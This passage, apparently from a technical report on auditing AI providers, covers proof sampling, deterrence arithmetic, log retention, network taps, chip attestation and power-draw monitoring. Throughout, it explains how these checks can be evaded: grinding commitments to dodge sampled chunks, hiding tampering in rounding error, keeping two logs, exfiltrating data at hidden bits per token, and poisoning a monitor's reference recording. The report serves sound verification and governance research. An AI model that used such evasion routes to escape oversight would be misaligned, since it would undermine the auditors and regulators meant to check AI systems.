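Proving five random chunks takes 22% of the time of a full proof but has only an 11.1% chance of catching a single false chunk. For the same total proving time, an auditor could demand full proofs for a random 22% of requests and would catch the false chunk 22% of the time. Partial proofs are worthwhile when a violation affects many chunks. If the provider ran a different model and committed to the values it actually computed, nearly every chunk would be false, and proving two random chunks would almost certainly expose the violation in 13% of the time of a full proof.

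A provider that falsifies only one or two chunks still has to compute all the others honestly, so it saves hardly any computation. Its aim would be to change an answer.

The largest test used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which has 163 chunks. The provider proved the first and last chunks and three chosen at random from the 161 in between. A single false chunk among those 161 would be caught with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. If the same false chunk recurred in every request, an auditor would need 37 independent audits for a 50% chance of catching it and 160 for a 95% chance. Sealing and proving took 21 minutes, and checking took 46 seconds. The software is far from practical use, because computing the answer in whole-number arithmetic took 13.5 hours with a context of eight tokens. The prototype also doesn't hide the weights.

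Lim and Yong's method can combine several requests into one proof. Twelve requests to TinyLlama took 182 seconds together, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. However, all twelve share one random choice of chunks, so an auditor should count them as one audit.

They also attacked their own protocol. If the provider can work out from its commitment which chunks the auditor will choose, it can keep making small changes to a false value until the selected chunks don't include it. On GPT-2 each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and even with ten random chunks the attack needed three attempts on average. The random choice therefore has to come from outside the provider, after the provider has committed to its values.

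*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a model owner and a dataset owner calculate how useful the data would be for the model. The protocol includes zero-knowledge proofs of a few random layers for a few random inputs. In the detection formula, α is the share of falsified inputs. If each falsified input has one false layer, d is the share of layers checked.

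Suppose a model has 20 layers and one layer's output is false on 20% of a large number of inputs. If all 20 layers are proved for each sampled input, the auditor needs 14 inputs for a 95% chance of detection, or 280 layer proofs. If only five random layers are proved per input, the chance of including the false layer falls to 25%, and the auditor needs 59 inputs, or 295 layer proofs. For a cheat this small, spreading the proofs over more inputs barely changes the number of layer proofs needed.

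### Rerunning blocks of a fine-tuning run

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, the system mentioned earlier that reruns samples of a fine-tuning run in secure hardware. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers over a few consecutive steps. The provider saves the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer, who later picks the blocks to rerun.

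The detection probability depends on how many blocks an attack has to touch. Jin and colleagues calculated it for Llama 3.1 8B, using blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider does | Blocks the customer checks | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
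| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10%, only blocks that read the data | 97.8% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The last row shows the single bad request again. The change fits into one block, so the customer finds it only when they happen to check that block.

A customer who knows what to look for can do much better than random sampling. Replaced training data first shows up in the blocks that read the data, so the customer can concentrate the checks there. The 10% in that row appears to be a share of all blocks. Only one block in eight reads the data, so the customer would be checking about 80% of the blocks that do.

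Jin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide changes within the rounding differences that the check has to tolerate. For inference in a common 16-bit format, an attacker often could, because changes small enough to pass as rounding could alter the output. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the attack was clearly distinguishable from them. For training, harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding differences, even in the 16-bit format.

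In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) also focus their checks, ranking a model's layers by their likely influence on the output and checking the most influential ones. For Llama 2, this adds 0.97% to the provider's computing time. They report up to 48% more robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method. The provider could calculate the same ranking and tamper with a low-ranked layer, so an auditor should also check some randomly chosen layers.

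### Random paths through a model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that samples individual values. The provider commits to every intermediate value of a computation. The auditor picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the values and weights that feed into it. The auditor then picks one of those input values at random and checks it the same way, and so on back to the prompt.

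For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof on the same machine took 388 seconds. The auditor needed about 12 milliseconds to check a path. The evidence for one path is about 3.4 MB. It reveals the weights and intermediate values along that path, so it is not zero-knowledge.

The method works well against a provider that runs another model. Llama 2 7B and its chat version differed measurably on every path tested. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge intermediate values that would make a false output look genuine, but none of the forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

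An attacker who changes very little is much harder to catch. If a layer has N values and the attacker alters one, a single path detects this with probability at most 1/N. Llama 2, for example, chooses among 32,000 tokens. A provider could run the right model and then raise the score of one token so that it is chosen. A random path starts at that score once in 32,000 times, so the auditor would need about 96,000 paths for a 95% chance of detection. Always starting at the chosen token would not fix this, because the provider could instead lower the score of the token that should have been chosen.

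Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no full guarantee against such attacks on language models. Lim and Yong's protocol blocks this particular attack because the provider always has to prove the last chunk, including the choice of token.

### From detection to deterrence

A low detection probability can be enough if the penalty is high. Lim and Yong consider a provider that gains g by cheating on one request. The auditor checks the request with probability a and detects the cheating with probability p, and the provider then pays a penalty F. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

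g < a × p × F.

In the test with the 70-billion-parameter model, p is 3/161 for a single false chunk. The penalty must be more than 53.7 times the gain if the auditor checks every request, and more than 537 times the gain if it checks 10%.

Under another common rule, the detection probability p should be at least G/(G + R), where G is the gain from cheating, R is the penalty, and p includes the chance that the auditor picks the request. Unlike the previous rule, this one assumes that a cheater who is caught also loses the gain. The provider keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays R with probability p, so cheating isn't profitable if (1 − p)G ≤ pR, which rearranges to p ≥ G/(G + R).

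Suppose the gain is €100 and the overall detection probability is 20%. The penalty has to exceed €500 if the provider keeps the gain, or €400 if it also has to give back the €100. The two penalties always differ by the amount of the gain, so for the 70-billion-parameter test with every request audited, returning the gain only lowers the required penalty from 53.7 to 52.7 times the gain. The difference matters more when detection is likely. If the auditor always catches the cheater, returning the gain is enough, but a provider that keeps the gain has to face a penalty larger than it. A regulator should set the higher penalty unless it can recover the gain, which is easier for fees that customers paid than for computing costs that the provider saved.

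Systematic cheating is easy to deter. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 10% of a million daily requests and saves one cent on each, or €1,000 a day. 299 reliable audits a day would almost certainly detect this, so a penalty slightly above €1,000 for each day of cheating would remove the profit.

Deterring a single valuable violation is much harder. If a company gains €1 million by falsifying one answer and the auditor checks 0.1% of requests, the penalty has to exceed €1 billion. The AI Act caps fines for large providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover, so only companies with a turnover above €33 billion could face a fine that large.

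Jin and colleagues argue that being caught even once permanently destroys trust, which could hurt a provider more than any fine. Both rules assume that the cheater weighs expected gains against expected losses. They offer little guidance on an employee who tampers with a model for personal reasons, or a government that orders a company to do so.

### What a 5% budget pays for

A FlashProve proof costs 72 times as much as the inference it covers, so proving every request would multiply the computing bill by 73. A provider willing to add 5% to its bill for proofs could cover 0.05/72 of its requests, or about 0.07%, which is roughly 690 a day if it handles a million.

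The proofs in Guo and colleagues' prototype ran on secure processors and took 400 to 900 times as long as inference on graphics chips. The cost ratio is probably lower, because the processors are cheaper than the graphics chips, but the table uses the time ratios.

| Cost of a proof relative to inference | Share a 5% budget covers | Proofs a day, out of a million requests | Smallest violation rate caught within a day (95% chance, d = 100%) |
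|---|---|---|---|
| 72 times | 0.069% | 694 | 0.43% |
| 400 times | 0.0125% | 125 | 2.4% |
| 900 times | 0.0056% | 55 | 5.3% |

At 694 proofs a day, the auditor would take about two weeks to reach the 10,000 proofs needed to catch violations on 0.03% of requests. A single bad request would still have a 99.93% chance of going undetected.

These figures assume that each proof covers the whole answer, but under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks only one output token. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model that would choose the same token as the committed model 80% of the time. A proof of one random token then has a 20% chance of exposing the substitution. To catch a provider that substitutes the model on 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 1,500 proofs instead of 299, and more if it has to tolerate mismatches from honest providers.

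### A percentage or a number of audits

The detection formula gives a number of audits, which is the same for large and small services. It therefore gives no basis for a law requiring providers to prove a fixed percentage of their requests. The figure of 0.07% comes from the budget and the current cost of proofs, and would be out of date as soon as proofs became cheaper.

The same percentage also produces very different numbers of proofs on different services. At 0.07%, a service with 100 million requests a day would produce about 70,000 proofs daily, far more than an auditor needs to find systematic cheating. A service with 10,000 requests a day would produce seven, and the auditor would need about six weeks to collect 299 proofs.

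Checking a higher percentage of requests is expensive and still doesn't reliably catch rare violations. Proving 10% of requests would cost 7.2 times as much as running inference for all of them, and a single bad request would still have a 90% chance of going undetected. To catch it with 95% probability, the provider would have to spend about 68 times its inference bill.

The arithmetic supports a fixed percentage only for commitments, which should cover 100% of requests. Commitments take little compute and let an auditor pick any request to check afterwards. For proofs, a regulator could decide how small a systematic violation it wants to catch and how quickly, measure how often the check detects a violation, and calculate the number of audits it needs. To catch violations on 0.1% of requests within a month, with a check that never misses, an auditor needs about 3,000 proofs a month, or 100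 a day.

If each proof costs 72 times as much as an inference, 100 proofs a day would add 0.7% to the inference bill of a service with a million requests a day, and 72% to that of a service with 10,000. A rule that requires the same number of proofs from every service would therefore need to exempt small services or let them spread their audits over a longer period.

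## What records to keep and how they are protected

If a provider commits to every request, an auditor can later pick any of them to check. The provider can respond only if it still has the data behind the commitment. Keeping all the data forever would let it respond to any check, but would take a lot of storage and expose years of private conversations to anyone who broke in.

### Tamper-evident logs

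A *tamper-evident log* doesn't stop anyone from changing an entry, but it lets others notice. The simplest kind is the hash chain, which the proposed training audit also uses to link its steps. Suppose a log has four entries, written as the numbers 12, 45, 30 and 8. As a toy hash, multiply the previous value by 10, add the entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. (A real log needs a function like SHA-256, because it is easy to find entries that give the same result under this one.)

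| | Original entry | Chain value | Entry after tampering | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 68 | **46** | 69 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 41 |
| 4 | 8 | 27 | 8 | 30 |

The provider publishes the last value, 27, at the end of the day. If it later changes the second entry to 46, the last value becomes 30, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch.

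If the provider never logged a fifth request, the chain still ends in 27, so checking it reveals no mismatch. The Merkle root in the first section has the same limitation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the software can protect only the events that reach it.

To check a hash chain, the auditor has to go through all of it. A Merkle tree is quicker to check, and it also lets the auditor confirm that a new log contains the old records unchanged. In the first section's example, records A to D have the root R = H(h_AB, h_CD). The next day, the provider adds records E and F, publishes the new root H(R, h_EF) and sends the auditor h_EF. The auditor hashes yesterday's R together with h_EF and compares the result with the new root. If the provider altered record C overnight and rebuilt the tree, the two won't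 match. This *consistency proof* needs a few more hashes when the old log doesn't exactly fill one side of the tree, but it stays short.

*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies it to billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). The software in the first paper processes more than 130,000 entries a second, fast enough to log a million requests in about eight seconds.

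A provider can still cheat by keeping two logs and showing the root of one to the auditor and the root of the other to its customers. Each log would be internally consistent. To rule this out, independent witnesses can sign each root, or recipients can compare the roots they receive. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, the logging system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), has neither safeguard.

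The provider can also rewrite entries until it publishes the root that covers them. With daily roots, it has up to a day to learn that an answer caused trouble and replace the entry. A root is only 32 bytes, so there is little reason not to publish one every few minutes.

### What each kind of record can answer

A provider can keep anything from a single root to a full copy of every conversation and every version of the model.

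| What the provider keeps | What it can answer later | What else the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle root alone | Whether a record that someone else kept is the one in the log | The record, its random number and its path |
| Activation fingerprint | Whether a given model processed a given text | The text and the weights |
| Finished proof | Whether the committed model gave a certain output | The commitment, the verifier software and usually the text |
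| Request and answer in plaintext | What the user asked and what the model replied | The logged hash, to show that nobody changed the text |
| Weights | What the model does with this prompt, or with any other | The text, the settings and the software |

The root is useful when another party has the original. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an AI model assesses research grant applications, and the evidence for each assessment includes a hash of the application. Anyone checking the assessment compares this hash with the original file, which the funding agency keeps in its submission system. A chat customer could do the same with a saved copy of the conversation, if the provider had also sent the random number and the Merkle path.

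Investigators need the model's weights to test it on new inputs. After an accident, they may want to know whether the model would have refused if the user had worded the request differently, and they can't learn this from a proof or a transcript of the original answer. They also need the provider's hidden instructions to the model and the safety filters in use that day, which a provider that archives only the weights may no longer have.

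### TOPLOC fingerprints

An activation fingerprint is a compact record of the numbers inside a model while it processes a text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Prime Intellect, describes one that uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of the answer. The company wants to verify answers from models running on other people's machines.

TOPLOC uses the output of the model's last layer, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this output is 4,096 numbers per token, so storing it for 32 tokens would take 262 KB. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values from every 32 tokens. It keeps the largest because rounding changes them relatively little, so an honest rerun on another chip should give almost the same values.

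The fingerprint also has to record where in the list these values were, and storing the positions would take more space than the values. TOPLOC avoids this with a polynomial. For example, suppose the two largest values are 5, at position 9, and 3, at position 14. Modulo 7, the positions become 2 and 0. The polynomial P(x) = x + 3 gives the right values, since P(2) = 5 and P(0) = 3. The provider stores the modulus, 7, and the coefficients, 1 and 3. Someone who reruns the model and finds the largest values at positions 9 and 14 can reduce the positions modulo 7, evaluate P and compare the results with the values they found. A modulus of 5 wouldn't work, because both positions would become 4. With 128 values, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the modulus takes the last two bytes.

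The checker runs the whole text through the model in a single prefill pass, so checking is up to 100 times faster than the original inference. In tests with 2,000 prompts, every honest answer passed and every answer from a different model failed. The check also caught hidden instructions the provider had added to the prompt, including a short one to always praise tacos.

These results are good for such a small record, but Ong and colleagues acknowledge some gaps. The check may miss the small difference between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic unless both runs use the same hardware setup. As with proofs of inference, a provider can also generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the correct model over it. Customers might also search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, to make an honest provider fail the check.

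Checking a fingerprint requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't check a closed model's fingerprints without help from the provider or secure hardware. A fingerprint may also reveal something about the text. Thomas and colleagues recovered prompts from a model's internal values, though they had far more of these values than a TOPLOC fingerprint contains. A provider still shouldn't assume that the fingerprints it keeps after deleting conversations are harmless.

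### Storage for a million requests a day

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, with 1,024 tokens each, and keeps records for six months, which is about 182.5 million requests. The table counts all 1,024 tokens as part of the answer and assumes about four bytes of text per token.

| Record | Per request | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 32 bytes | 6 GB |
| Plaintext | 4 KB | 0.75 TB |
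| TOPLOC fingerprint | 8.3 KB | 1.5 TB |
| Score records for the audit by Guo and colleagues | 1 MB | 190 TB |
| The last-layer values behind TOPLOC, in full | 8.4 MB | 1.5 PB |
| FlashProve proof | 18.78 MB | 3.4 PB |

Six months of hashes would fit on a cheap memory stick. The plaintext takes less space than the fingerprints, so a provider that deletes conversations does so for privacy or legal reasons, not to save storage.

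The 3.4 PB figure for proofs is based on generating one proof, covering a single output token, for every request. At the 100 proofs a day calculated in the previous section, six months of proofs take up 343 GB.

A provider that makes proofs only on request has to keep the plaintext and weights until a proof is requested. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 GB in a 16-bit format, so 20 versions would need only about 16 TB.

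### Rolling windows and checkpoints for training

The weights change at every training step, and the developer can't keep every version. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 GB at two bytes per weight, so keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 PB. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a *rolling window*, in which the developer saves the weights at every step and deletes the oldest copy each time it adds a new one. A window of 100 steps needs 81 TB, which they consider modest compared with the storage that large clusters already have.

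But the window covers little time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If the run took 100,000 steps and the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, each step would take about a minute, and a window of 100 steps would cover a little over an hour and a half. An auditor who waited until the end of the run would find only the last 100 steps, so the auditor has to freeze the hash chain and issue challenges throughout the run. Proving a full step would take about seven hours, so the developer must copy the challenged weights elsewhere before they leave the window.

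For older steps, the developer can replay the training from a saved checkpoint. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, this requires the weights plus the state of the optimiser, the position in the dataset, the random seeds, the number formats and the order in which the chips add their results. If execution is deterministic, the auditor can then compare the replay with the Merkle roots from the original run.

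The optimiser's state makes checkpoints large. If the developer stores Adam's two running averages in 32-bit format, they add 3.24 TB to the 810 GB of weights, for a total of about 4 TB. The 81 TB window doesn't include these averages. The window is enough to repeat a step's forward and backward passes, but checking the weight update also requires the averages, which the developer gets from a checkpoint and a replay.

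Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take about 405 TB over the whole run. To reproduce a randomly chosen step, the developer would have to replay 500 steps on average, which would occupy the whole cluster for about eight hours and cost about $500,000 in a $100 million run. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would cut the average replay cost to $50,000 but take about 4 PB. An auditor who expects to make many late challenges should ask for frequent checkpoints, since the storage is a one-time cost and the developer pays for each replay.

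A replay also needs the training data. If an author has a document removed from the dataset, the developer can no longer repeat any step that used it, or any later step until the next checkpoint.

### Deleting the text and keeping the commitment

The same problem arises with conversations. When a user asks the provider to delete a conversation, it can erase the text and leave the hash in the log. The Merkle tree stays intact, so the auditor can still check every other entry. But if the auditor picks the deleted entry, the provider can't produce the text that matches the hash. A proof of inference completed before the deletion may not help either, because in most such proofs the verifier has to know the prompt.

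The provider should delete the commitment's random number along with the text, so that nobody can use the number to test guesses about a short message.

Deleting text from every backup is difficult, so some systems encrypt each record with its own key, which the provider destroys to delete the record. If the log contains hashes of the encrypted records, it doesn't have to change. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its records by default and can disclose events one at a time, which would suit this approach. However, nobody can prove that no copy of a destroyed key exists. The length of an encrypted record can also reveal information about its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that in medicine, a large record may indicate a scan or a long clinical note, and proposes audit records that are all the same size.

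Data-protection law limits how long a provider can keep the text. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for data a company has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems should count as such a duty once they apply. A chat service has a weaker case for refusing to erase data, because the Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to log their answers. A voluntary audit scheme would not create a legal duty either. In China, rules in force since 2023 forbid providers of public AI services from unlawfully retaining records that can identify a user, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains.

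A dishonest provider could use these rights to hide tampering. Suppose users delete 5% of their conversations and the provider tampers with another 1%. If it marks the tampered ones as deleted, the auditor finds 6% of entries missing instead of 5%, which is hardly suspicious. Cerebro's rule that a party without its data fails the audit would catch this provider, but it would also fail every honest provider that deleted data as the law requires. A better rule might be to accept a missing record only if the log contains a deletion request signed by the user. The provider could still invent users and sign requests for them, but it couldn't easily forge a request from a real customer.

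Choosing the sample early also reduces the conflict. The provider publishes its root each night, the auditor picks 100 entries the next morning, and the provider keeps only those conversations for the audit. Over six months it would store 18,250 conversations instead of 182.5 million. This works well for random audits, but it doesn't help when someone becomes suspicious of a particular answer months later, unless the customer has kept a copy.

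### Zero data retention

Many business customers pay for *zero data retention*, a promise that the provider will not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Under such a contract, the provider can keep hashes but has no text to check against them later, so the customer has to keep the text as evidence.

Some providers did not keep this promise. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing *canary tokens*. These were fake login details and unique web addresses that Dragos could trace to a specific prompt if anyone used them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, at least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and none knew until Dragos told them. In two of the three cases, some of the stolen requests were marked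 for zero retention. Systems at an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the web addresses in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection.

On 22 November 2026 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, responded by dropping three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). It will restore the label only after checks. Two days later the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses.

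MiniMax's explanation is plausible. A company can break a retention promise without anyone deciding to, because the team that runs the model may delete every prompt while another team's security software keeps part of each one.

Canary tokens are an easy test that any customer can run, but they reveal a stored prompt only when someone uses what is in it. A provider that stored every conversation and never used any of them would pass. Cryptography can't rule this out, because a commitment can show that a record existed but not that every copy has been deleted. An auditor checking a zero-retention promise has to inspect the provider's systems, including backups and security logs.

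Text that a provider keeps for good reasons can also leak. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers of an incident involving prompts from June and July 2026. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the company had collected samples for software testing, and that one of its AI coding agents published a login credential that gave access to them. An archive of plaintext for auditors would carry the same risk on a larger scale.

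### How long to keep the evidence

The minimum period follows from how challenges work. Let C be the time during which someone may challenge an answer, R the time the provider has to respond, and K the time for which it keeps the evidence. A challenge may arrive on the last permitted day, and the provider still needs the data while it prepares its response, so

K ≥ C + R.

If customers have 90 days to challenge an answer and the provider has 14 days to respond, the provider must keep the evidence for at least 104 days. Once someone challenges an answer, the provider must keep the evidence for that answer until the dispute is over, including any appeal.

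If the retention period K is shorter than the period for challenging answers, honest providers will fail audits for following their own deletion schedule, unless the audit excuses missing records, in which case dishonest providers can escape by waiting until the records are deleted. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5, a right to challenge answers for six months would have been useless after the first month, except to customers who kept their own copies.

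The rule applies to everything the check needs. A provider that keeps the text for a year but deletes the old weights after a month can show the model's outputs, but can't prove that the committed model produced them. Checking a proof also requires the commitment and a working copy of the verifier software, which are small but easy to lose in an upgrade.

The right length for C depends on the kind of audit. Random audits can start as soon as the provider publishes a root, so a few weeks are enough. Challenges based on suspicion need much longer, because people may not learn of a problem for months. The leaked Together AI prompts came mainly from four days between 24 June and 14 July, and the company disclosed the leak on 21 November, 130 to 150 days later. A customer challenging those requests after the disclosure would have been too late under a 90-day limit and only just in time under a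 six-month limit.

Six months therefore seems a reasonable minimum for systems that can cause serious harm, and it matches the AI Act's minimum for high-risk logs. For ordinary chat, the privacy risk is harder to justify. At a million requests a day, a break-in would expose 30 million requests if the provider keeps them for 30 days and more than 180 million if it keeps them for six months. A provider could keep chat text for 30 days, the auditor's random sample for six months, and anything connected to a reported incident until the investigation ends.

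The provider can keep hashes much longer. Ten years of them would take up 117 GB, and a customer or a court could use them to authenticate an old conversation long after the provider had deleted its own copy.

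## Tying the proofs to the machines that did the work

Proofs cover only the work that a developer records. Suppose a developer owns 1,000 chips. It runs a chat service on 700 of them, logs every request and proves any answer the auditor picks. It secretly trains a model on the other 300 and doesn't log that work.

The developer could report an operation coverage of 100%, because it has evidence for every operation in its log, even though the real figure is about 70%. No proof about the log can show how much work the machines did in total. The auditor has to get that total from something the developer doesn't control, such as the cables into the building, the chips or the electricity they use.

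### Network taps

A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The auditor receives only hashes of the traffic. If the auditor later picks a hash, the developer has to produce the data behind it and show that its declared work explains that data.

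Each side suspects the other's electronics. The developer worries that the auditor's device will leak its secrets, and the auditor worries that the developer will smuggle data past the device. The design deals with both worries:

1. Some fields in a network packet can hold almost any value, so they could carry a hidden message. The device overwrites them with random numbers.
2. The two sides make these random numbers together. Each commits to a number, and then both reveal. If the developer has 0110 and the auditor has 1011, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number.
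3. The device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
4. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the auditor through an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives the developer a copy of the same light, so the developer can check that only correct hashes leave the building.

The two sides don't have to trust any of the same processors, but both have to trust the splitters, which contain no electronics and are easy to inspect, and the physical security that keeps other cables and transmitters out of the building.

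A tap at the boundary makes it harder to get the results of a hidden training run out, but it does not detect the run. If a checker tolerates small differences between an answer and its rerun, the answers can still carry some hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues put this hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the developer controls every answer.

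In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the auditor measures this leftover. The auditor picks an output at random, and the developer shows how well a permitted computation predicts it. A token the computation predicts with certainty can't carry hidden data, while a token it gives a one-in-two chance could carry about one bit.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their device in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built devices that clean packets at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

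To audit training, the auditor may also need to monitor the links between machines inside the cluster, as in the training audit by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. These links carry far more data than the outside cables, so taps on them might have to record only a random sample.

### Chips that vouch for their software

Instead of installing its own taps, the auditor could rely on network cards in the developer's servers. A card with its own processor could hash everything the server sends and sign the hashes. The auditor would then have to know that the card runs the right program, which is the purpose of *remote attestation*. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes how it works:

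1. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip hashes the software and settings it started with. It signs this hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The auditor checks that the signature is genuine, that the hash matches an approved version, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check stops the developer from replaying an old statement.

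Main processors and some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, also support attestation. On these chips, the approved software would be the program that runs the model, and the hash can also cover the weights and the provider's hidden instructions. A developer could then show that a particular model handled a request without revealing the model.

To rely on attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its key management, and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. That last assumption is bigger in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. Companies usually use attestation to protect their data from a cloud provider that has little reason to attack its own chips. In an audit, the company under scrutiny owns the chips, so it can take them apart and may have reason to. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting held by FAR.AI and the Center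 for AI Safety, current systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research and development before regulators can rely on it.

Attestation also covers only the chips that the auditor queries. A developer with 1,000 chips could provide valid attestations for 900 and leave out the other 100. Checks on where chips are located can help, but they often depend on the same kind of stored key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

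### Counting chips, hours and electricity

With a reliable list of chips, an auditor can compare the work the chips could have done with the work the developer declares. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work explains 500,000 of them, the developer has to account for the other 220,000 as idle time, repairs or failed jobs. At half their peak speed, the chips could do about 4 × 10^23 operations in those 220,000 chip-hours, four times the amount above which the European Commission may treat a model as general-purpose. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a register of large clusters that could supply the list, but the European and American laws described earlier create no such register.

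An electricity meter seems a natural way to check whether chips were really idle, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. On Nvidia's A100 chips, they measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format.

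Even if the auditor knows that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the energy per operation can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. The auditor has to allow for the higher figure. If the work used only the lower figure, the remaining 1.09 picojoules per declared operation are enough for about two hidden operations, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

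The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given this limit and the uncertainty about idle power, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the meter cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity refers to the declared format, and hidden work could use a faster one. Real schedules may never reach this upper bound, but in an actual test the researchers hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity without exceeding the meter's limit.

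The bound falls to 0.059 under much stricter conditions. The auditor has to rerun the declared work on similar hardware, know the chip's clock speed during the original run, and assume that the chip was in use throughout and that the hidden work resembles one of two measured model layers. Nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed independently. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1 even if the auditor reruns the work, so a meter alone is a poor way to count operations.

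Electrical measurements are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A statistical model, fitted only to the declared work of answering prompts and idling, raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the answers, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

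The result depends on a clean reference recording. If the recording leaves out a kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, and the auditor notices the mistake. If the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 honest ones was enough to make the monitor miss one form of hidden training, with no extra alarms on honest work. The auditor can test the monitor with known training work, but this monitor would have passed because it still detected ordinary training.

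Kimpson used a small model on a single GPU, and the hidden work was always training. An undeclared chat service might look much more like the declared one than training does. He also didn't test the monitor against a developer that adjusts its methods to defeat it.

An auditor can also check for hidden work by filling all of a machine's unused memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A machine that had overwritten the data to make room for hidden work couldn't answer from its own memory. It could fetch the missing pieces from another server, but that takes one to two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 microseconds locally. Apparently no one has yet used such small delays to tell one server's memory from another's over a network. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would also take tens of minutes and interrupt normal work.

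### The low-trust design

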